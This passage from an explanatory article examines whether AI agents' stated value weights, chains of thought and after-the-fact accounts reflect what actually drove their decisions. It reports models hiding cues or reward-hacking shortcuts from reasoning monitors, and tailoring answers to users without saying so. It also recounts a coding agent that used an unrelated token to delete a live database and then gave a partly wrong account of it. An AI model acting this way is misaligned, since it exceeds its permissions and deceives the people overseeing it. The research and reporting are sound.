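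Companies do not usually give their agents random preferences, so the researchers also tested native preferences, which a model has without special training. They invented another 100 choosers, such as Jean Valjean buying breakfast cereal, and let the models assume what each would like. After training in self-report, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, although the training had covered only the original choosers.

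This suggests that practice on artificial cases could improve reports about ordinary ones. But in ordinary cases, common sense could explain accurate reports. A model could assume that Valjean wants cheap cereal, choose on that basis and report a heavy weight on price for the same reason. Some of the gain may also come from learning to use the scale. A model that always chose the quieter option might give noise a weight of +80, meaning that noise matters. That would look wrong, and the training examples would teach it to write −80.

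### What a correlation of 0.54 means for a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer picks two attributes at random and uses the stated weights to judge which one the model gave more weight. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve, the reviewer would be right about 68 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.54, and about 77 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.75. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

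The sizes of the stated weights are less reliable than their order. Knowing the stated weight would reduce the typical error in an estimate of the revealed weight by only about 16 per cent at a correlation of 0.54, and by about a third at 0.75. In the supplier example, raising the weight on cost from 0.5 to just over 0.57 made A the better choice. A reviewer could not tell from stated weights this imprecise whether the agent's actual weight on cost was above or below that threshold.

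The model's reported weights may be somewhat closer to the revealed weights than these figures indicate. The researchers estimated each chooser's revealed weights from only 50 choices, and random error in those estimates lowers the correlation even if the model's report is right.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open why the reports were accurate. The models may have examined their own workings in some sense, but the experiment did not test this. Alternatively, training a model to choose as if high ceilings were bad might also teach it, as a side effect, to write that high ceilings are bad. The explanation affects how far the result can be extended, even if a reviewer cares only that the reports are accurate. A side effect of one kind of training might not appear when a model acquires its habits in another way.

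### Naming the most important factor

A reviewer may ask only which factor mattered most instead of asking for a full list of weights. Freedman and Toni had their models name that attribute along with each choice. It matched the attribute that contributed most according to the fitted weights, which is the one with the largest βᵢ*d*ᵢ in favour of the predicted option, 61.0 per cent of the time. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match 25 per cent of the time, and picking at random from only those that favoured the chosen option would match more often.

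In many of the mismatches, the top two attributes contributed almost equally, so naming the second was hardly a mistake. The models disagreed with the fitted weights 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases with the narrowest gap between the top two, compared with 11 per cent in the quarter with the widest gap.

In 314 cases, the fitted weights pointed to one attribute and the model named another. To find out which was right, the researchers deleted one attribute from the description and asked the model to choose again. Deleting the attribute indicated by the fitted weights changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, while deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36 per cent. The fitted weights were therefore the better guide to what the choice depended on, though the named attributes also mattered in many cases.

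The models also rarely gave absurd answers. When the researchers replaced one of a drug's attributes with the thickness of the border on its label, the models named border thickness in only 0.2 per cent of cases. Their remaining errors are hard to spot, because safety is a plausible reason to give even when the model chose the drug for its efficacy.

Accuracy varied widely between models and subjects. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named the expected attribute in 85 per cent of policy choices, whereas GPT-5-nano without it did so in 37 per cent of software choices. Extended reasoning improved accuracy in all three subjects for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen3-14B. It did not do so for Ministral 3, but that comparison was between two separately trained versions of the model. A company could not safely assume that a result for one model and one type of purchase would apply to another.

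### The costs behind a diagnosis

Unlike supplier choices, which involve known scores, many decisions also depend on how likely something is. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), language models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision for each patient. The three value weights represent how bad a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral are.

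Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed diagnosis a loss of 5 and a deferral a loss of 0.5. The expected loss from diagnosing the disease is the probability that the patient is healthy, and the expected loss from ruling it out is 5 times the probability that the patient is ill.

| Chance of disease | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Rule out |
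| 30% | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 70% | 0.30 | 3.50 | 0.50 | Diagnose |

With these costs, a consistent decision maker rules out the disease below a 10 per cent chance, defers between 10 and 50 per cent, and diagnoses it above 50 per cent. Conversely, someone who sees a model switch decisions at 10 and 50 per cent can infer that it treats a deferral as half as bad as a false alarm and a tenth as bad as a missed diagnosis.

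Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability of disease in one conversation and for a decision in another. They then used a three-option version of the logistic model to find the costs that best explained the decisions. Separately, they asked the models to state the costs, once for the disease in general and once for each patient in a sample.

The four tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, the last with both minimal and high reasoning effort. The table shows how often a model's actual decision was the lowest-cost one under each set of costs.

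| Model | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, per patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

When GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had three options, its stated weights predicted its choices less accurately than random guessing would. All the models gave missed diagnoses more weight relative to false alarms in their statements than in their decisions. A hospital that read these statements would think the software put more weight on avoiding missed diagnoses than it did.

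Llama's decisions matched the costs it stated for each patient about as often as they matched the fitted costs, with an overall gap of less than one percentage point. The gap was small because Llama's decisions were less regular than those of GPT-5 with high reasoning, so fitted costs predicted them less well. The two models had similar scores for stated costs, so Llama did not describe itself especially well. In three of the four tasks, Llama's stated costs matched its decisions more often than the fitted costs did. For heart disease, the stated costs matched 68.0 per cent of decisions and the fitted costs matched 49.5 per cent. This can happen because the fitting method chooses the costs that make the whole set of decisions most probable, and these do not always give the most exact matches.

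Some of the high scores for fitted costs were also easy to achieve, because in some tasks the models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost close to zero predicts that. This probably explains the most extreme result, in which GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched the fitted costs in 98.6 per cent of diabetes cases and its own stated costs in none. The researchers also scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they had used to fit them, which raises the scores, though probably only slightly because so few numbers were fitted.

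Revealed weights can also change with the prompt. When the researchers added the model's own earlier probability estimate to the question, the models became more decisive, as if they had put more weight on avoiding deferral. Their decisions also became more regular, and refitted weights matched between 85 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the model. Revealed weights therefore apply to a particular model and form of question, and a company that redesigns its agent's prompts would need to estimate them again.

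### Why the two experiments disagree

GPT-4o's reports in the first experiment were moderately accurate, while those of some of the newer models in the medical experiment seemed to barely reflect their actual priorities. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked. Plunkett and colleagues asked each model how heavily "you believe you weighted" each attribute. Yamin and colleagues told each model that it was helping to design a decision support system and asked what the relative costs "should be".

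A model could recommend sensible value weights and still fail the test, because its decisions may not follow them. Similarly, a doctor might say that missing heart disease should count as ten times worse than a false alarm, while knowing that tired doctors do not always act that way. The medical results show that the models' decisions did not follow the value weights they recommended, but this is weaker evidence that the models would misreport the weights they used.

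The two prompts also described deferral differently. In the cost prompt, deferring meant sending the patient for further testing. In the decision prompt, the researchers asked the model whether it could decide if the patient was likely to have the disease, and counted "no" as a deferral. A model might answer "no" because the evidence was limited, without considering the cost of further tests.

The scoring also differed. A correlation can be high even when the sizes of the weights are badly wrong. Suppose the true weights on a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral are 5, 1 and 0.5, and a model states 20, 1 and 0.5. The two lists have a correlation above 0.99. But the expected loss from ruling out disease in the patient with a 5 per cent chance rises from 0.25 to 1, which is more than the 0.5 for deferring, so the stated weights favour deferring. A test that counts matching decisions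 would detect this error, which barely lowers the correlation.

Errors in the stated probabilities are a less likely explanation. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, the typical fitted cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5 per cent.

The most accurate reports in the first experiment came from models that had practised describing their weights. The fairest comparison with the medical models is the test of native preferences before that practice, where the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. A reviewer can probably expect an ordinary commercial model's accuracy to be closer to those figures than to 0.75.

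### Telling a model which weights to use

A company might avoid the problem by writing the weights into the agent's instructions. The agent's report of its weights would then be correct as long as it followed the instructions. Yamin and colleagues tested this by giving the models a set of costs and estimating their revealed costs again.

The revealed costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, defined as moving 80 to 120 per cent of the required distance. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was the most likely to stop short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

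The researchers also predicted how much each instruction would improve the decisions if the model adopted the new costs exactly. These predictions correlated only moderately with the actual improvement (0.56), but the correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used the costs the model had really adopted. The first predictions therefore seem to have been less accurate mainly because models did not fully adopt the costs they were given. A purchasing department that sets the cost weight at 0.6 could run the same check by giving the agent a few hundred invented choices and checking whether the revealed weight is near 0.6.

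Instructions seem to work less well as the list of priorities grows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then put each model's own ranking into its instructions before presenting it with moral dilemmas. This made a few models follow their rankings more closely, but many followed them less closely, including all the Claude models tested. Earlier work cited in the paper found a gain of about 23 per cent with three values and only 4 per cent with six. Instructions that list three purchasing factors may therefore work, but a long corporate code of values probably would not.

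Another method alters the weights to probe a decision the model has already made. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) first ask a model to classify a text, such as a film review, and to state its confidence, the factors behind its answer and the weight of each. They then change the weights slightly at random, send them back with the same text and ask for its new confidence. After many repetitions, they fit a straight-line formula that shows how the model's confidence changes with each factor's weight.

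The formulas explained between 16 and 42 per cent of the variation in confidence, depending on the model and the type of text. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence on film reviews was the most predictable. The researchers also reworded the texts to strengthen or weaken particular factors, and the formulas predicted the model's new confidence with fairly small errors. This suggests that the factors are connected to the model's answers.

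The repeated questions mostly test whether a model responds to weights that somebody gives it. They do not show that the stated weights produced the original answer, and Chen and colleagues write that they are not trying to establish whether the factors are causally correct. A purchasing model that picked supplier B because it was listed first might well become less confident when told to give speed less weight, and the formula would then count speed as a reason for the choice.

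The researchers also applied the method to medical case studies and asked three gastroenterologists whether each factor pushed the diagnosis in the direction they would expect. Agreement ranged from 0.46 for Mistral Large to 0.70 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.64 among the doctors. This respectable result shows that the explanations are plausible to experts, but it does not establish that they are faithful.

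### General principles and particular choices

People also ask models about broad values, such as whether they put fairness before profit. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific situations. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then what a driverless car should do if it could avoid five pedestrians only by hitting one other person, or two. On average, the chance that a model followed a given principle differed between the general question and the specific cases by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

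Some of these differences are not contradictions. Someone can accept one death to save five people but hesitate when it would save only two. In another test, a model that opposed gender stereotypes had to complete a sentence about a nurse with either "she" or "he". Either answer is compatible with opposing stereotypes, unless the model consistently writes "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers.

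Forcing models to choose between values has a large effect on the results. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "it depends" or "both equally" when comparing values in the abstract, then ranked the values using only the firm preferences. For one large Llama model, this raised the correlation between the ranking and the model's choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to around zero because so few choices remained.

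This suggests that reviewers should let an agent say that two factors matter about equally. An agent that has to rank speed against reliability may produce an order unrelated to its decisions. When neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract comparisons, more capable models tended to match their stated values more closely (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but there was no clear relationship when every choice was forced.

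Wang and colleagues object that the choices in *Alignment Revisited* were hypothetical. In their own experiments, a model had to carry out whichever task it chose. All 20 models, including GPT-5.4, tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers did not ask the models to state their weights, so nobody knows whether the models would have mentioned this preference. It could easily affect an agent's work, for example if the agent had to choose which supplier's failings to report first, and a form with fields only for cost, speed and reliability would not record it.

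### How well people do

People cannot directly read out their value weights either. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, and then to report how much weight they had given each of nine attributes. In two studies of homes, the average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86. For films, where people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, it was 0.57.

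About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, and they could score almost perfectly by naming it. Excluding these people, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Decision scientists who had not seen the results expected only 0.44 on average, so people know their own weights better than these experts thought.

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models' correlations of about 0.75 with the human figure of 0.80. The comparison is rough because the people were describing their own tastes, had just made the choices and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they made them. The models were describing imaginary characters in a new conversation, with no record of what they had chosen. The human result for films is about the same as GPT-4o's result before any practice in self-report. This evidence gives a manager no strong reason to trust a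 human buyer's account of simple trade-offs far more than the account of a model trained to give one.

People did have one clear advantage, as they evidently knew something about their weights that their choices alone did not show. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

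Language models may be in the opposite position. *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) compares what models report about themselves with their measured behaviour, such as flattering users or gaming the scoring of a task, and finds an average correlation of only 0.04. When a model received a record of its own past behaviour, the correlation for its predictions about itself rose to 0.19, but an outside analyst with the same record reached 0.28. The study measured broad tendencies, not weights in a particular choice, so the result does not contradict the better figures for trained models. It suggests that a company with a log of its agent's past purchases would learn more by having someone else analyse the log than by asking the agent about its values.

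## Written reasoning compared with the causes of the decision

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Because this reasoning comes before the decision and may have helped to produce it, a reviewer may consider it better evidence than the weights a model states on request. But it can omit something that affected the decision, and a reviewer can't detect the omission from the text alone. Researchers therefore introduce a cause themselves and check whether the model reports it.

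### Planting a cause

The standard test has four steps.

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say A.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the model now answers C, the cue probably changed its answer. The researcher keeps these cases and sets the rest aside.
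4. A person or a second model reads the written reasoning and checks whether it mentions the cue.

A model that switches to C and writes a page of chemistry without mentioning the professor fails the test.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). One cue was the order of the answer options. In the worked examples in the prompt, the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' reasoning never mentioned the order. The purchasing agent would be doing much the same thing if it picked supplier B because B came first in the list and then gave B's speed as the reason.

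In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave hints to newer models that had learned to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

The reasoning in such cases can be very convincing. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. When researchers traced the model's internal activity, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that gives 4.

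Disclosure rates vary widely between tests. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39 per cent in one test and 59 per cent in another, which Barez and colleagues cite. In the second test, the rate for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, was 7 per cent. Experiments from 2026 have examined why the rates differ.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

Most cue tests put the cue in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from emails, documents and databases that it opens with software tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the cue's location matters, using 15 open-weight models.

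In one of their scenarios, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue shows whether the user leans liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as Slack messages or browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result.

The standard was also stricter than usual. The reasoning had to include an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, because a model can mention a preference once and then follow it throughout without recording that it chose to.

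All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to infer the preference. They also stated it less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

The researchers calculate the share of answers that follow a preference without disclosing it by multiplying the share that follow it by the share of those whose reasoning does not disclose it. If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning discloses this in 80 per cent of them, 10 per cent of all answers follow it without disclosure. If the reasoning discloses it in only 20 per cent of them, the figure is 40 per cent.

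Each topic had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the user's preference by chance, and a model that happened to agree with the user would have had nothing to disclose. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue. The exact rates also depend on which model judges the answers. A second judge found more disclosure in every model but reproduced the main findings.

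Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed it for seven of the 15, though for some this was partly because they became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

If a purchasing agent finds an email thread in which a manager praises supplier B, the thread could influence its choice. All 15 models disclosed less when information came through a tool, and less when it came as raw material. The thread would meet both conditions, so someone supervising the agent may be less likely to learn of its influence from the written reasoning.

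### What gets lost before the final answer

A reviewer may see only the agent's final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 12 open-weight models. The study gave the models misleading hints on 498 exam questions and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint | Share of cases |
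|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have found the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with 88 per cent for someone who also read the reasoning.

The models mentioned deferring to a professor in both their reasoning and their final answer 59 per cent of the time. When the hint was information they were not supposed to have, such as a leaked answer, they mentioned it only in their reasoning in 63 per cent of cases. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 20 per cent of cases, and Step-3.5-Flash did so in 95 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of its 819 final answers.

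The 88 per cent cannot be compared with the 25 and 39 per cent in the 2025 experiment because the methods are too different. Young searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which could appear for other reasons. A model's reasoning can also mention the professor and then present the answer as worked out independently. Young counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including some that the models would have given without it. In a companion study, he found that the choice of method could shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

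The answer often left out information that was in the reasoning, but almost never contained information that the reasoning lacked. This pattern is much more certain than the amount of information lost. A company that wants to know why its agent chose something should therefore keep the reasoning as well as the summary.

### From reasoning to decision to action

Cue tests check for omissions in the reasoning. They do not check whether the decision follows from the stated reasoning, or whether the agent acts on its decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two steps separately by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker.

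A poker player facing a bet can compare equity, the estimated chance of winning the hand, with pot odds, the share of the final pot that the player must pay to stay in. Paying 10 chips towards a final pot of 60, for example, gives pot odds of 0.167. In the main test, the agent wrote four labelled lines before acting: its equity, the pot odds, the rule it was using and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the bet).

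In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. The agent wrote "call" instead, explaining that the hand was only marginal against several opponents.

The action very reliably matched the stated decision, as long as Wang read the decision from a labelled line. The table shows how often the two differed.

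| Model | Decision inferred from free text | Decision read from a labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few cases | 1.4% |

The software that read the text caused the high figures in the middle column. An agent might write that it could call but that raising was stronger, and a program searching for the last recommended action could easily pick the wrong one. DeepSeek-Reasoner's figure is less certain than the others because the model wrote the labelled line in only 62 per cent of its responses.

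The step from reasoning to decision was weaker. Wang compared Haiku's decisions with those of a fixed rule based on simulated odds, and could diagnose 653 that differed. Haiku misjudged its chance of winning in 38 per cent of these, and another 29 per cent were borderline. In the remaining 218 (33 per cent), Haiku contradicted the rule it had just written down, and all but one of these decisions were too cautious. Such contradictions made up only 8 per cent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

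Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats cut the contradictions from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of its decisions. This supports Wang's view that the agent could do the arithmetic but was hedging.

Hedging may have been sensible, though, because the rule is crude. A player who can stay in without betting more has pot odds of zero, so the rule requires a raise with almost any hand. Haiku may really have called because it faced several opponents, as it remarked. If so, its free text was more informative than the rule on the line above. Similarly, a purchasing agent could print the company's weights, find that they favour A, and recommend B because A "feels risky". The reviewer would then need to ask about that risk, since the weights don't include it.

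Wang's method compares an agent's statements with one another, so it needs no planted cue and could run on every real decision. Software could take the weights and scores that a purchasing agent writes down, recalculate the totals and flag any recommendation that does not match. But the method cannot find a cause that the agent never wrote down. An agent that chose B because of its place in the list, and then wrote scores that favoured B, would pass. A cue test could catch that agent but would miss a contradiction like the one in the poker hand.

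### The case against calling it an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning should count as an explanation only if somebody has verified it. They expect it to identify every important cause of the answer and correctly describe how those causes led to it, but not to describe every internal calculation.

Besides the cue tests, there is evidence from cases where the written steps cannot have produced the answer. In one, a model wrongly calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then later used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

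One explanation for why written reasoning can differ from the causes of a decision is that a language model does many calculations in parallel, while a text can describe only one sequence of steps. Several internal routes may lead to the same answer. For example, a model whose reasoning includes the line "144 = 12 × 12" may still give 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes that line. This explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from small models.

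For the same study, GPT-4o classified 1,000 papers on written reasoning to estimate how many researchers rely on it. It classified 21.7 per cent of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as building a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's actual computation. An earlier version of the study, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the share at almost 25 per cent overall and 63 per cent among papers on autonomous systems. The estimate for autonomous systems has since been revised to 38 per cent. The estimates for individual fields are based on few papers and clearly depend on how the papers are classified.

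### Two replies

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks the cue experiments have made people too pessimistic. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that the usual hints, such as "the answer is C", are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. The model does need written reasoning to work out a hint that takes several steps to decode.

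METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were as simple as the original hints, and others were hidden in puzzles. METR distinguished strict faithfulness, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, from relaxed faithfulness, which also accepts reasoning that shows every major step. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, the reasoning meets the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the numbers came from.

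METR collected 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out some reasoning. The model plausibly failed the relaxed standard in only three of them. METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. The o3 judge correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It still detected about 99 per cent of the uses when the clues were trivial, even though models often failed to acknowledge such clues.

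Even a monitor this accurate would raise many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the monitor would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one in five flagged runs would have used a clue.

The task also made detection easier than it would be for a purchasing decision. When a model gives the right number for a problem it cannot solve, its reasoning has an obvious gap. Supplier B is a reasonable choice, so reasoning that leads to B would look normal whether the cause was B's speed or its place in the list. A current model can probably also compare two suppliers on three factors without writing anything down, which makes the decision more like METR's trivial clues than its puzzles.

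Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that cue tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any readable text has to leave things out, so it can omit a cue and still describe part of the real process. They tested this on three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) that failed the standard cue test at least 80 per cent of the time.

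One of their arguments is weak. They had each model answer the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the cue. For the professor cue, this chance was almost 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that the reasoning was merely incomplete. But the chance rises with more attempts for any model that sometimes mentions the cue. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a *p* of only 13 per cent gives 89 per cent for 16 attempts. A reviewer also normally sees only one explanation. With two less conspicuous cues, extra attempts made little difference.

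Their other argument is much better. They combined questions and reasoning from different runs to separate two ways a cue can affect an answer. The numbers here are invented.

| Question shown | Reasoning shown | Probability of the cued answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | Written without the cue | 0.10 |
| With the cue | Written without the cue | 0.30 |
| Without the cue | Written with the cue present | 0.35 |

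The second row differs from the first only in the question, so the cue's direct effect is 0.20. The third row differs from the first only in the reasoning, so the effect that passes through the reasoning is 0.25. For the professor cue, Zaman and Srivastava found an effect through the reasoning for every model and task, even though the reasoning they used did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore helped cause the decision and was not merely a justification added afterward.

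For the two suppliers, seeing B first would lead the agent to write mainly about B's strengths, and this one-sided text would then lead it to choose B. B's speed would have helped cause the decision, but the reviewer would not know that the order of the list had made the agent write so much about speed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, reached a similar result without planting cues. They found patterns of activity in five small models that roughly correspond to concepts, and selected those that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared concepts made the answer much less probable, while removing other concepts made little difference. In a case study, some of the concepts that affected the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

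Barez and colleagues and METR disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues agree that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring, and they accept that cue tests can overstate the problem. METR says that people should not take the text at face value. The experiments support METR's view that a monitor can spot elaborate misconduct that a model has to plan in writing. But Barez and colleagues have the stronger case when a reviewer is approving a purchase, because the reviewer needs to know every factor that could have changed the decision, including any cue that changed the answer. If the written reasoning omits that cue, the reviewer lacks the information whether the omission is called "unfaithful" or "incomplete".

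### Penalties that teach silence

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative if it rewards the model for what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run penalized the model for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and the penalty also affected the model's written reasoning.

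During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The runs were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. However, Barez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models also learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

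A company could create the same pressure without meaning to. Suppose reviewers tend to reject proposals that discuss drawbacks, and the company uses their verdicts to train the purchasing agent. The agent could learn to choose options with fewer drawbacks, which is what the company wants, or it could learn to stop mentioning drawbacks.

### When the reasoning does not mention a drawback

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that some factor affected a decision, then finds no mention of it in the model's written reasoning. The more often the model reports the factors that affected its decisions, the more this omission should reassure the reviewer. The table assumes that the model never mentions a factor that had no effect.

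| Factors that mattered and that the model reports | Chance that an unmentioned factor mattered |
|---|---|
| 25% | 43% |
| 39% | 38% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The first two rows use the disclosure rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 from the 2025 experiment. At those rates, a factor's absence from the written reasoning is almost no evidence that it played no part in the decision. The evidence is even weaker if the model sometimes mentions irrelevant factors too.

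Negative factors are a particular worry because the standard cue test hardly covers them. The test keeps only cases where the cue changed the answer, and a negative factor is one that was outweighed, so it didn't change the answer. The closest equivalent is a case where the cue pointed to a different option and the model kept its original answer. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models keep their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, and many models often fail to mention the cue in these cases too. When they don't mention it, the text doesn't show whether they considered the cue and rejected it or ignored it.

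An agent's instructions can require it to name the strongest reason against its proposal. This would make a missing drawback easier to notice, but the agent could still name a minor one. A more reliable test is to swap the order of the suppliers, or raise B's price in stages, and run the agent several times on each version, because its answers vary.

Such checks work only for factors somebody suspects. In the cold-storage case, reasoning that never mentions the bay could mean that the agent checked it and found no conflict, that it found a conflict and decided B was still worth it, or that it never looked. The first would be reassuring, and the other two would be reasons to stop the order. If the company logs the files and calendars the agent opens, the reviewer can at least see whether the agent looked at the warehouse bookings.

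## Agents' accounts of their own actions after something went wrong

An owner can also ask an agent to explain its actions after it has caused damage. In two widely reported accidents, a coding agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a company's data and then answered questions about why. Other evidence has since confirmed some of the agents' answers and contradicted others.

### PocketOS, April 2026

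On Friday 24 April 2026, Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate system for testing. According to his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It searched unrelated files, found an access token he had created for managing web domains, and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that stored PocketOS's data. The command deleted the live database in nine seconds, and apparently its backups too.

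In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf that the command carried a valid token and took effect immediately. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. Crane says he did not know that the token gave access to everything in the account.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote a long confession.

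| The agent's statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Right. Crane and Railway agree |
| It broke its rules | Largely right. Crane says the rules match Cursor's instructions and his own |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | A full log would settle this, but Crane's post includes only the delete command |
| The deletion was irreversible | Wrong. Railway recovered the data |
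| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Nothing confirms or refutes this |

Only the guess about staging explains the deletion. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which includes reporting from an interview with Crane, says the storage volume had the same name in staging and in the live system, so the guess is believable. But an agent that had never considered the live system could have written the same sentence afterwards.

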